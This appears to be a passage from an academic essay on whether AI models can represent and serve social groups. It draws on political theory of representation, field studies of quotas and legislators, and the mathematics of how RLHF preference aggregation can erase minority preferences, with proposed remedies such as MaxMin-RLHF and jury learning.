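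Zheng and colleagues argue that the data can't determine which of these targets to use. Matching the real workforce makes sense if the purpose is to simulate it. For invented characters, they prefer matching each group's share of residents, because the workforce reflects past discrimination and other barriers that fiction need not reproduce. They are wary of giving every category an equal share, because splitting a category raises its members' total share even when the population hasn't changed. If the four categories are Christians, Muslims, Hindus and nonreligious people, Christians get 25%. Splitting Christians into Catholics and Protestants raises their combined share to 40%.

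The choice of target greatly affects how a model scores. Zheng and colleagues generated 51,840 characters across 12 places and six roles, and compared their race, religion and sexual orientation with those of residents. The models' average distance from the resident population was between 0.51 and 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing the same characters with equal shares instead changed the scores for individual combinations of place, role and format by about 0.3 on average.

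As Zheng and colleagues note, a model that hits the chosen target can still stereotype a group. Half the CEOs in a model's stories might be women, but all of those women might have inherited their companies from their fathers. A developer would have to read the stories to notice, because counting identities wouldn't reveal the pattern.

### When preferences mislead

A developer could avoid these judgments by asking a group's members which answers they prefer, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that satisfying human preferences, an approach it calls "preferentist", is the wrong goal for AI. A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another but not why, and the reason usually involves a value such as honesty or health. If one annotator picks an answer because it is honest and another picks it because it is short, a reward model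 trained on their identical choices has little basis for scoring an answer that is honest but long.

Preferences also adapt to what people can get, as the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued. In the neighborhood with the same-day lenders, residents who expect every bank to turn them down may have stopped wanting a bank loan. A developer who trains a model on their choices would then treat the effects of past refusals as the residents' considered wishes.

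Annotators' choices may not reflect their own welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of users who say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. That answer may be a fair guide to their immediate enjoyment, but it leaves out their legal and moral views. When annotators rank answers for harmlessness, they apply a standard the developer gave them. Even people's sincere preferences about their own conversations can be a poor guide to what is good for them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that users might prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding.

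The usual reply is that departing from people's preferences risks paternalism. People often know things about their own lives that an adviser doesn't. Some residents might avoid the credit union because it requires documents they can't safely show, and a model that overrode their choice would harm them. Fulay and colleagues' results support this worry. When models estimated what was good for voters in the long run, the estimates shifted toward the models' own defaults, and they shifted most for Republicans and people on low incomes.

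Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align each system with standards for its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. They do not want a model to impose its own theory of the good life. In their account, a good assistant does not assume it knows for certain what a person values. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. This approach is reasonable for advice, because the user still decides. It helps less with a model that screens job applicants, because the applicants do not give the model its instructions. They would have to influence the standards, and an employer has little reason to let them.

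### Whether interests exist before someone claims to represent them

Preferentists and their critics both tend to assume that a group already has interests, which a model can serve or neglect. The British political theorist Michael Saward questions that assumption in *The Representative Claim* (2006). He points out that delegates and trustees both need the interests of the people they represent to be fixed and knowable. But he thinks would-be representatives "read in" interests more than they "read off" them. In his view, they portray a group as having certain interests and then offer themselves as the right people to pursue them.

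In Saward's scheme, a *maker* puts forward a *subject* that stands for an *object*. The object is related to a *referent*, and the maker offers the claim to an *audience*. When Boric launched LatamGPT, he was the maker and the model was the subject. The object was a region with a common identity to defend, and the referent was the hundreds of millions of people who live there. Many of them were also in the audience, and any of them could have rejected this portrayal of the region. Saward imagines such a person replying, "who are you to tell me what I want?" In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed voters as deeply concerned about immigration, and much of the audience did not accept the claim.

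A chatbot can repeat a description of a group in millions of private conversations, where it may not look like a political claim. If it keeps telling young Bolivians what Latin Americans care about, a later survey may find that they have come to care about it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system judged by whether people get what they want could pass by respecting their wishes or by shaping them.

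In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, Thomas Fossen, a philosopher at Leiden University, defends a more moderate view. He separates acting for someone from portraying someone as something. A lawyer acts for her client in court, and in her closing speech she portrays him as an innocent bystander. The speech may change how others see the client, but he existed before she described him. Fossen concludes that representatives can shape the people they represent and still have a duty to respond to them.

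Saward's objection is strongest for interests that depend on a shared identity. People who have claimed to speak for Latin America may have done much to shape what counts as "Latin America's interests." But a tenant needs somewhere to live, and a patient needs 20 mg of a drug instead of 10, whether or not anyone has made a claim about them.

### What a test of service would measure

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) summarizes a decision-making system by an "impact vector", which describes how its choices affect individuals' welfare once it is in use. A test of whether a model serves a group could use this form, with one entry for each person. Researchers would have to follow what happens to people to fill in the entries, because comparing the model's answers with a survey doesn't provide that information.

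Suppose researchers test the eviction adviser by recruiting 200 tenants from the refugee community who face eviction. They choose 100 at random to use the model and give the rest the usual leaflet. Six months later, 60 of the model's users are still in their homes, compared with 45 of the others. These figures would greatly overstate the benefit if 20 of the 60 had wanted to leave with compensation but the model's advice persuaded them to stay. The researchers therefore need to record each tenant's aim at the start. They should also track outcomes such as debt, which affect people's opportunities whatever their aims, and let tenants help choose which outcomes count.

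To test responsiveness, the researchers could give the model the same case with different goals. Its advice should change if the tenant wants to leave instead of stay, but not if only the tenant's name or dialect is different. Afterwards, they could show tenants the options the model did not recommend and ask whether they object to what it did. If the aims of tenants who used the model have moved toward its usual advice while other tenants' aims have not, the users' satisfaction is weaker evidence that the model served them.

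The researchers should report results for women, older people and other subgroups separately. They also need to include people who never use the adviser. If landlords buy the same model to screen applicants, the community could lose more homes through the screening than it keeps through the advice.

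## When resemblance leads a representative to serve a group

Political scientists have run similar tests on human representatives, comparing what a group gets when officials belong to it with what it gets when they don't. If members generally serve their group better, resemblance is some evidence of service, and a developer might hope the same holds for models. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on why these officials do better, because a model may lack the traits or motives responsible.

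Resemblance alone is not enough. In the early 1970s, New Hampshire had more women in its legislature than any other US state, but the political scientist Irene Diamond found that most of them did not see themselves as acting for women (Mansbridge 1999, *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*). The job paid $200 a year and attracted many older homemakers who had little desire for a political career.

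### Why excluded groups want members in office

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes four arguments by the political theorist Anne Phillips for having members of historically excluded groups in office. First, they serve as role models, and people who see them may gain the confidence to lead. Second, their presence partly compensates for past and continuing injustice, which can leave people willing to trust only members of their own group. Third, they can raise interests that other politicians have overlooked. Fourth, a more diverse legislature may draw more people into politics and gain legitimacy. The third argument is the most directly about whether representatives serve their group. The role model argument would hold even if women in parliament voted exactly as men do.

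Mansbridge answers the question in her title with a "contingent yes". She thinks descriptive representation is worth some loss in other values in four situations, two of which concern how well representatives serve a group.

One such case is when mistrust has damaged communication between the group and everyone else. In 1970, Senator Birch Bayh was a leading supporter of the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed American women equal rights in the Constitution. He suggested wording modeled on the existing guarantee of racial equality, but the amendment's campaigners rejected it as too weak. They distrusted Bayh, and did so even more after an aide reportedly called them "hysterical". Too few states ratified the amendment, partly because nobody was sure what it would do. Mansbridge thinks that Bayh's wording would have removed much of the doubt, and that a powerful woman in the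 Senate might have persuaded the campaigners to accept it. Nobody can test that, but there is some evidence on whether people are more likely to contact a representative who resembles them. One study found that Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative if the representative was Black, but a similar study found no such effect for women.

Resemblance can also help when a group's interests on an issue are still "uncrystallized", meaning that parties and candidates have not yet taken positions on it. In 1993, Carol Moseley-Braun was the only Black member of the Senate. A colleague tried to use an amendment to an unrelated bill to renew the patent on the insignia of the United Daughters of the Confederacy, which included the Confederate flag. Moseley-Braun objected and persuaded enough senators to change their votes to defeat the amendment. She had almost certainly never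 mentioned the patent in her campaign, and her voters would not have noticed if she had let it pass. They could still have predicted her reaction, because they shared the experience behind it.

Mansbridge's remaining situations concern the political system more broadly. If people once considered a group unfit to rule, seeing its members in office can change that belief, both inside and outside the group. Members of a group that has faced discrimination may also accept a legislature's decisions more readily if some legislators come from their group.

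Mansbridge also separates voting from discussion. A right-handed politician who fears losing left-handed voters has reason enough to vote for their interests, but may never think of left-handed surgeons when a committee discusses the design of surgical instruments. In theory, one left-handed member could raise the point. Mansbridge gives several reasons why a disadvantaged group may need more than one representative. Multiple representatives can develop ideas together, support one another against a skeptical majority and sit on more committees. People within the group also disagree, so a single representative can't convey its range of views.

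### Why not every member will do

Pitkin objected that descriptive representation leaves "no room for representation as accountability". A representative who behaves badly still resembles the voters. Resemblance may also weaken accountability, because voters who see one of their own in office may stop checking what that person does. A Black member of Congress told the political scientist Carol Swain that Black voters' loyalty to their incumbents was both an advantage and a disadvantage. Mansbridge expects this danger to shrink as more members of a group compete for office. She notes that prominent Black organizations opposed the nomination of Clarence Thomas, who is Black, to the Supreme Court.

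A representative who belongs to a group may speak mainly for part of it, as in Young's example of the Latino representative who speaks mainly for straight Latinos. Mansbridge describes an Illinois commission of 16 members, including one Black woman, that proposed changes to the state's law on sexual assault. The law required an accused man to show that the woman had consented. Whether to require this was a harder question for Black women, given the history of lynching and the racism of many police forces, and it is unclear whether the commission discussed it. Insisting that only women can represent women can hide such differences, because it implies that any woman can represent all women.

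Mansbridge responds by justifying descriptive representation by a group's history rather than by any nature its members share. She would ask whether elections leave the group with fewer seats than chance would give it, whether its members think they can represent themselves, and whether dominant groups ever deliberately kept them out. On this approach, special measures are no longer justified once the barriers to the group's representation are gone.

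The political theorist Suzanne Dovi agrees that excluded groups need members in office, but she doesn't think all members are equally suitable, because some betray the worst-off people in their own group. She prefers candidates who have strong mutual ties with those people, which a candidate's race or sex can't establish. Mansbridge (2023) likewise holds that which representatives are preferable depends on the context. For a developer choosing annotators, this would mean asking whom they know and listen to, as well as which demographic groups they belong to.

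### What happened when women led village councils

In 1993, India amended its constitution to reserve a third of village council leaderships for women, in councils chosen at random. *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) studied 265 councils in two districts, one in West Bengal and one in Rajasthan. Because chance decided which councils had to elect a woman as leader, differences in spending between those councils and the others are very likely due to the quota. The researchers surveyed wells, roads and other facilities, and collected the complaints and requests that villagers had submitted over six months. The table uses figures from *Influencing the Provision of Social Services through Mandated Female Representation in Policymaking*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized studies of poverty.

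| | West Bengal | Rajasthan |
|---|---|---|
| Share of complaints about drinking water | Women 31%, men 17% | Women 54%, men 43% |
| Share of complaints about roads | Women 31%, men 25% | Women 13%, men 23% |
| Effect of the quota on drinking-water facilities | 9 more | 2.62 more |
| Effect of the quota on road conditions | 18% better | 8% worse |

The most telling result is that roads improved in the state where women complained about them more than men did and got worse in the state where women complained less. If women leaders simply liked building roads, or were better at it, roads should have improved in both states. The researchers found no evidence that the leaders' inexperience, poorer backgrounds or lower expectations of re-election explained the pattern. Complaints show what people want, so the study is more direct evidence of responsiveness than of improvement in women's lives,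 though a nearer supply of clean water almost certainly helped.

### Whether officials help people who can't vote for them

A politician may serve a group only to win its votes. Broockman (2013), in *Black Politicians Are More Intrinsically Motivated To Advance Blacks’ Interests*, points out that the Indian leaders might have sought women's votes because they expected men to vote against them. To separate motivation from strategy, he tested how American politicians treat people outside their districts. In November 2010 he emailed all 6,928 state legislators as "Tyrone Washington", a name that strongly suggests a Black man, and asked how to get unemployment benefits. He randomly varied whether Washington claimed to live in the legislator's district or in a distant city in the same state.

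Broockman could use 5,593 of the emails, including 364 to Black legislators. Non-Black legislators were 27.5 percentage points less likely to reply if Washington lived outside the district, compared with 14.7 points for Black legislators.

These drops make the difference look larger than it was. Broockman's estimates imply that Black legislators answered about 46% of emails from their own districts and 32% from elsewhere, while other legislators answered 56% and 29%. Black legislators were only three points more likely to help the outsider, and the rest of the difference came from answering their own constituents less often. But Black legislators tend to represent different kinds of districts from other legislators. When Broockman compared legislators of the same party from similar districts, both groups answered constituents about equally often, and the drop for outsiders was 18.5 points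 larger among legislators who were not Black. That comparison is much better evidence that Black legislators were more willing to help a Black stranger for no reward.

Broockman's experiment is still not conclusive. He sent no emails under a typically white name, because there were too few Black legislators to divide into more groups. The experiment therefore can't rule out that Black legislators were more willing to help any unemployed person. But he found that Democrats, who support unemployment benefits more strongly, answered outsiders no more often than Republicans did, which is evidence against that explanation.

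### Why caste quotas achieved less

India also reserves council presidencies for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official names for groups with a long history of exclusion. Dunning and Nilekani (2013), in *Ethnic Quotas and Political Mobilization*, studied these quotas in Karnataka, Rajasthan and Bihar. Villages take turns having the quota, and for some pairs of villages, which one had it at a given election was nearly random.

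The quotas had little visible effect. *Do Party Politics Undermine Ethnic Quotas?*, Kopas's summary of the study, reports that people from disadvantaged groups were 1.6 percentage points more likely to report getting a job or benefit from a council with a quota, and 3.4 points more likely to report getting a job through India's rural employment program. Both estimates were smaller than their margins of uncertainty, so they are compatible with no effect or a moderate one. Spending on four welfare programs showed no clear difference either.

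Party mattered more than caste. Belonging to the president's party raised a villager's chance of getting a job or benefit by as much as 30%. National parties fund many local campaigns and bring several castes together, so a president may owe more to party supporters from other castes than to poor members of the same caste. Dunning and Nilekani also read speeches by an invented candidate to villagers, randomly varying the candidate's caste and party. Villagers were more likely to say they would vote for the candidate if they shared a party than if they shared a caste.

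The two Indian studies may have reached different results because they measured different things. Both looked at the heads of village councils and both included Rajasthan, so neither the office nor the state explains the difference. A well serves everyone nearby, but a council gives jobs and benefits to individuals, so it can easily use them to reward party supporters. Women and men also wanted different things, and a leader could respond by moving money from roads to water. Poor people of most castes presumably want jobs, so a council head who favored one caste would have had to take jobs from others whose votes the party needed.

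In *From quotas to classrooms*, Owens, Upward and Vinod (2026) found no significant difference in general development between state legislature constituencies reserved for Scheduled Castes and similar ones without a quota. They cite an earlier study's explanation that national parties choose these legislators and that most of their voters come from other groups. But the quota did raise private school enrollment, by 1.6 percentage points for all children and 0.8 points for Scheduled Caste children. A 2010 law required private schools to offer a quarter of their primary places free to poor and minority children, and officials enforced it very unevenly, so a determined local politician could make a difference. The quota also brought in younger legislators and more women, so the legislators' caste may not be the only reason enrollment rose.

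A stronger form of quota seems to achieve more. In some areas, India permanently reserves half the council seats, and the leadership, for Scheduled Tribes. *Representation and Development Across Groups* (Gulzar, Haas and Pasquale, 2018) compared nearly a quarter of a million villages and found that these quotas brought the tribes significant benefits from the rural employment program. Members of a group seem to serve it best when they control a decision that matters to it and don't depend too heavily on people who want something else.

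### Whether the same mechanisms exist in a model

These cases suggest five ways resemblance could lead to service. First, a woman who leads a village council may have to fetch water herself, so she has a stake in the result. Second, the Black legislators who answered a stranger seem to have been motivated to help. Third, Moseley-Braun raised an issue that nobody had asked her about. Fourth, the Indian village leader is the only full-time member of the council and has wide discretion over its decisions. Fifth, she stays in contact with villagers through office hours and public meetings, and an earlier version of Chattopadhyay and Duflo's study found that women took part more when the leader was a woman.

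| Mechanism | Text corpus | Paid annotator from the group | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared stakes | None, though its authors may have them | Yes, if the model will affect the annotator's community | None |
| Motivation to help | None | Possibly, but the developer sets the standard for judging answers | Only what training produces, which may be unreliable |
| Raising new issues | Only issues that people wrote about before the developer collected the text | Only if the developer asks for more than rankings | Possible, if someone gives it a suitable task |
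| Discretion over decisions | None | Over single judgments, but not over how anyone uses the model | Some, within limits set by the developer and its customers |
| Continuing contact | Ends when collection ends | Continues with the community, but may end with the developer | Frequent with users, but they can't change the model unless the developer retrains it |

The comparison with human representatives works best for information about overlooked needs. In the Rajasthan study, 19% of women's complaints were about welfare programs, compared with 3% of men's. A council could use a model trained on those complaints to find needs it had missed. Similarly, posts by left-handed surgeons could improve a model's advice on instrument design. A corpus might even do better than one representative, because it can include many members of the group who disagree, provided that training preserves their disagreement.

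But the same study suggests that information may achieve little by itself. Villagers could also bring complaints to councils without a quota, and those councils still provided fewer water facilities. Better data could help if women spoke up less when the leader was a man, but not if the leader heard them and preferred to spend the money on something else.

Initiative is harder to compare, because a developer could set a model to read every new bill and report anything likely to offend or harm Black Americans. Such a model might well have caught the amendment on the Confederate insignia. But it would have no vote in the Senate, and it would keep monitoring bills only as long as someone wanted the reports.

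A model that sounds like a group can also mislead its members. Voters treat a politician's accent and choice of words as signs of shared experience, so politicians imitate them. Attempts to seem familiar with a group can fail, as when President Gerald Ford, campaigning among Mexican American voters in Texas, bit into a tamale without removing the husk. A model fine-tuned on a community's speech can imitate its members far more convincingly without having had any of their experiences. Users might then trust the model as they would a neighbor and check its advice less carefully.

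A fluent model also doesn't show that a group's members are able to govern. By building and controlling a speech system, Te Hiku Media probably did more to show that Māori have this ability than any foreign company could by adding Māori speech to its data.

### Service without resemblance

Where people already know a group's interests, a developer could reasonably reply that none of this matters, because it can train a model to pursue those interests directly. Mansbridge's right-handed politician votes correctly out of fear of losing, and legislators who were not Black answered more than half of Tyrone Washington's emails when he lived in their districts. The eviction adviser helps a refugee tenant because it knows housing law and asks what she wants.

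The philosopher Wendy Salkin also questions the claim that only members can understand a group. If outsiders can't understand a group's values without living its members' lives, a member can't make them understand either. Most arguments for sending a member assume that the audience can learn from what the member says, and a developer can presumably learn from it too.

The reply is weaker for uncrystallized interests. A developer can't train a model toward a goal that nobody has articulated, so the developer would need group members to report new problems as they arose, and a reason to keep listening. Legislators who were not Black answered about half as often when Washington could not vote for them, and a company may similarly lose interest in a community that brings it little revenue.

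Outsiders can nevertheless be the right representatives in some cases. In Salkin (2024), *Speaking for Others*, the subject is informal representatives, whom an audience treats as speaking for a group although nobody elected them. Salkin allows outsiders to take this role when no suitable member is available, or it would be unwise for one to speak, and the group would benefit. She identifies five situations that give strong, though not always decisive, reasons to allow it:

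- The place where people are discussing the issue excludes members of the group.
- Speaking would put an unreasonable burden on members.
- The audience would probably find an outsider more believable.
- Members explicitly ask an outsider to represent them.
- Members would have to reveal that they belong to the group, which could expose them to serious harm.

A model could help in several of these situations. Tenants without legal status might risk deportation by testifying against a landlord, but a charity could use a model to translate and summarize their accounts without naming them. A small community that receives constant requests for annotators might prefer that developers reuse what its members have already said. Using a model is more troubling when the audience is prejudiced. If officials believe a model's summary of a community more readily than the community itself, using the model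 may win the community a favorable decision but leave the prejudice in place.

Salkin also warns that an outsider can displace group members better suited to the role. Her example is Bono, the Irish singer who campaigns on poverty and HIV/AIDS in Africa. The journalist George Monbiot complained that because world leaders saw Bono as the representative of the poor, they did not invite the poor to speak. A company that can question a model of a community at any hour for almost nothing may see even less reason to invite people from that community to speak.

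## What preference aggregation does to minorities

A developer that wants to hear from a community directly can pay its members to judge the model's answers. But when the developer combines their judgments with everyone else's in the usual way, a group that supplies 40% of the judgments can find that only about 2% of the model's answers reflect its preferences.

### From shares of annotators to shares of answers

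Suppose annotators compare two answers to the same question. Sixty percent prefer answer X, 40% prefer answer Y, and everyone who prefers Y belongs to one community. Developers usually convert such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a reward, r, and that

P(an annotator prefers X to Y) = exp(r(X)) / (exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y))).

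Dividing this by the probability of the opposite choice gives exp(r(X) − r(Y)). To fit the data, that ratio has to be 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the gap between the two rewards is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The reward model still encodes the disagreement, since anyone could calculate the 60–40 split from the gap.

The disagreement can disappear when the developer fine-tunes the language model to earn high rewards. If only reward counted, the best policy would be to give X every time, and a 51–49 split would produce the same result as a 99–1 split. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model as it stood before this step. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

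(its probability under the reference model) × exp(r/β).

This follows from a short calculation with two answers, X and Y. Suppose the reference model gives X with probability q and the new model gives it with probability p. A small increase in p adds reward in proportion to r(X) − r(Y) and adds penalty in proportion to β × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))]. These are equal at the best p, so the new model's odds of X against Y are the reference model's odds multiplied by 1.5^(1/β).

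If the starting odds are even and β = 1, the odds of X are 1.5 to 1, so the model gives X 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives X about 98% of the time. The table shows the share of X for other starting points.

| Share of X under the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
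| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

The model matches the annotators in only one cell of the table. A weak penalty exaggerates the majority's lead, which may partly explain why fine-tuned models so often put nearly all their probability on one survey option. A strong penalty keeps the model close to what it learned before anyone gave feedback, so a community with little text in the pretraining data may start at a disadvantage that its annotators can't make up.

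Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the distortion would remain even if the reward model captured people's preferences perfectly. They call the extreme case, in which a minority's preference virtually vanishes, "preference collapse". When they generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually made one answer in each pair vastly more probable than the other. One likely reason is that an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer tends to be far less probable than a short one. Developers often stop training before it reaches the optimum, which reduces the distortion but doesn't change the optimum itself.

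Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the best policy is proportional to exp(r) alone. The model would then give X 60% of the time from any starting point. The bonus would also encourage nonsense if it applied to every possible string of text, so they limit it to answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability. In their main comparison, this cut the mismatch between the language model and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model. Llama's text became somewhat less fluent on a standard measure. The experiment compared the language model with a reward model, not with people, so it doesn't show whether any minority got more of the answers it preferred.

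Whether 98% is a fault depends on what the annotators disagree about. Micha (2025) explains in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the usual way of fitting rewards assumes a single truth that everyone perceives imperfectly. If X gives the right date for a battle and 40% of annotators misremember it, a model should give X every time. If the question is how to discipline a child, the 40% may simply have different values, and this method treats those values as errors.

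Giving the community more weight doesn't produce a proportionate result either. If the developer counts each of the community's judgments twice, its share of the data rises from 40% to 57%. With β = 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to give X or Y, the trained model gives Y about 95% of the time, leaving the former majority with 5%. Drawing annotators by lot has the same limitation. A panel that mirrors the public's 60–40 split still produces a model that gives X 98% of the time. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, which proposes such panels, states that it does not try to solve aggregation in general.

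### Why this is not simple majority rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that reward learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. With only two answers, the majority's choice always gets the higher reward, but with three or more, it may not get the highest.

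The proof assumes that the reward model is not given the identity of the annotator who made each judgment, or anything else that explains why annotators differ. It also assumes that annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, that the data is unlimited, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

In a version of the example with a third answer, Z, 60% of annotators rank the answers X, Y, Z, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

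| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers X to each of its rivals, which makes X the Condorcet winner. But Y gets the highest reward because it has the highest total. Here the rule helps the minority, which ranks Y first and X last, because the majority also finds Y acceptable.

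The help depends on Z, an answer that everyone ranks below Y. Without Z, the majority's answer would win by 60 to 40. In practice, a language model generates the answers that annotators compare, and the developer decides which ones to show them. The developer can therefore change the winner without excluding any annotators or altering their judgments.

Annotators can also change the outcome by lying. If slightly more than a third of the majority falsely claim to prefer Z to Y, then Y's total falls below 1.2 and X wins. A coordinated group could do this without misreporting its first choice. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that, without further assumptions, any method that removes every incentive to lie will in some cases fall well short of the policy that serves annotators best overall.

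Real reward models can't give each answer any score they like, because they have to calculate scores from features that answers share. Micha considers reward models that simply add up weighted features, such as length and politeness, and tests them against two requirements:

- **Pareto optimality:** If every annotator prefers one answer to another, it should get the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** If some available reward function ranks every pair of answers as a majority does, the method should produce that ranking.

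The usual method fails both. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), the learned reward can be higher for an answer that everyone rejected in favor of another. This can happen because a single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous one wrong.

Micha describes a method that meets both requirements, based on a rule that ranks options by how many others they beat in majority votes. The method would protect a minority's view when everyone else shares it. In the three-answer example, however, it would favor X, so it gives the minority less than the flawed method does.

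### What comparisons leave out

An annotator who slightly prefers response X to response Y and one who finds X disastrous each contribute a single judgment. Suppose giving X instead of Y makes 60% of users better off by 1 unit and the other 40% worse off by 5. The average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, but X still wins the comparison by 60 to 40. If the minority lost only 0.1 each, the average effect would be 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = +0.56. Both cases produce identical data, so the developer could not distinguish them by collecting more comparisons.

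Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American high school students on applying to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. As a result, some poorer students never find out how they could afford college, while the majority only saves a few seconds of reading.

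Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove more generally that no method can always rank answers by their average benefit if it learns only from comparisons and has no information about why annotators differ. The usual method gets the ranking right if disagreement follows the same random pattern for every answer. That might be true when annotators are merely careless, but it isn't true for the Pell Grant, where disagreement depends on income.

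Asking people to rate how much an answer matters to them would add the missing information, but it would also reward exaggeration, and one person's "5" may not mean the same as another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. An angry faction can give the same high rating as a student who needs a grant.

They suggest a partial remedy: have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range shows the developer that some unrecorded difference is affecting people's judgments. They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the reward model had no information about which standard applied. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot.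 With one version of the new method, using the low end of each range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

A developer could use the low end in the same way to avoid answers that some unidentified group strongly dislikes. But the experiment involved two standards of judgment, not two communities. The method also still learns from comparisons, so it can't reliably measure what each side stands to lose, even when it detects that people disagree.

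Another option is to limit the harm directly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* derives methods that maximize total welfare while keeping the harm to any person or group below a set limit. With a limit of 1 unit per person, the developer in the first example would have to reject X. But to apply the limit, the developer needs an estimate of the 5-unit harm, which the comparisons don't provide.

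### Protecting the group that does worst

Several methods try to keep track of groups separately instead of blending everyone's judgments into one reward. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first prove that a single reward model must fit a distinctive minority badly. The mismatch between its settings and those that would suit the group is at least

ε × (1 − η) / (4D),

where η is the group's share of the annotators, ε measures how much more distinctive its preferences are than any other group's, and D is a limit on the size of the features that the reward model uses. The mismatch grows as the group gets smaller or more unusual. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't remove it, because the bound holds even with unlimited data.

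They then tested a single reward model on two groups of simulated annotators, played by GPT-4 with different instructions. They changed the ratio between the groups and measured how often the reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
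| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even when the minority made up a third of the annotators, the reward model predicted its choices no better than chance (50%). Simulated groups probably disagree more neatly than real ones, so accuracy may fall less steeply in practice. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds that averaging serves minorities worse, but again in a controlled setting.

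MaxMin-RLHF uses a chosen number of reward models instead of a single one. It assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During fine-tuning, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest reward and trains the language model to raise that reward. The aim is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, an idea from egalitarian theories of social choice.

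Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin training on three pairs of simulated groups, with GPT-4 also judging the results. By the minorities' standards, the model's answers beat the starting model's only 45–46% of the time after ordinary training on a 10-to-1 mix, but 56–60% of the time after MaxMin training. The majorities did no worse, with win rates of 54–56% after ordinary training and 55–58% after MaxMin training. The test used only 50 prompts, so the majorities' small gains may be due to chance.

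In a small experiment on film reviews, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. Ordinary training produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin training, which optimizes for the worst-off group, produced short, positive ones. MaxMin could satisfy both groups because a review can be both positive and short.

When two groups want different answers, they can't both get the one they want. If each group gains equally from getting its preferred answer, MaxMin training produces each answer half the time, whether the minority is 40% of the population or 1%. This protects a very small group well, but it lets 1% of people decide half the answers, which the other 99% could reasonably call unfair.

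Bradley–Terry rewards also make it hard to identify the worst-off group, because they reflect how consistently people choose, not how much they care. If 90% of one group prefer X to Y, the gap between the rewards is ln(9), or about 2.2. If 60% of another group do, the gap is 0.41, even if its members have far more at stake. The Bradley–Terry model also determines only the gaps between rewards, not their level, so a developer has to choose a zero point for each group before saying which is worst off.

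A small group also supplies little data for learning its reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF performs significantly worse when some groups contribute much less data than others. The paper proposes learning the traits that groups share from everyone's judgments, so that a small group's data is needed only to learn what is distinctive about that group.

Group-robust optimization has a similar goal but doesn't require a separate reward model for each group. The developer labels every judgment with the annotator's group, and training puts more weight on whichever group the model currently fits worst. Suppose 90% of judgments come from group A and 10% from group B, and the model's average error is 0.3 for A and 1.2 for B. Ordinary training would favor a change that reduced A's error to 0.25 and raised B's to 1.4, because the overall error would fall from 0.39 to 0.365. Group-robust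 training would not favor this change, because it would increase the error for B, the group the model already fits worst.

Prioritizing the worst-fitted group doesn't guarantee it a good result. A group may have a high error because its members disagree among themselves, and extra weight won't resolve that. The developer must also choose the groups in advance, so a minority within a minority gets no protection unless someone has labeled it. *APPA* (2026) uses a gentler version, which gives every group some weight and increases the weight of groups that scored poorly in earlier rounds.

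In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, developers explicitly choose which groups to include. A model learns to predict how each annotator would judge an answer. The developer then specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom four belong to the community, and the system combines the predicted verdicts of annotators who match that specification. Sorensen and colleagues have suggested testing models against such juries.

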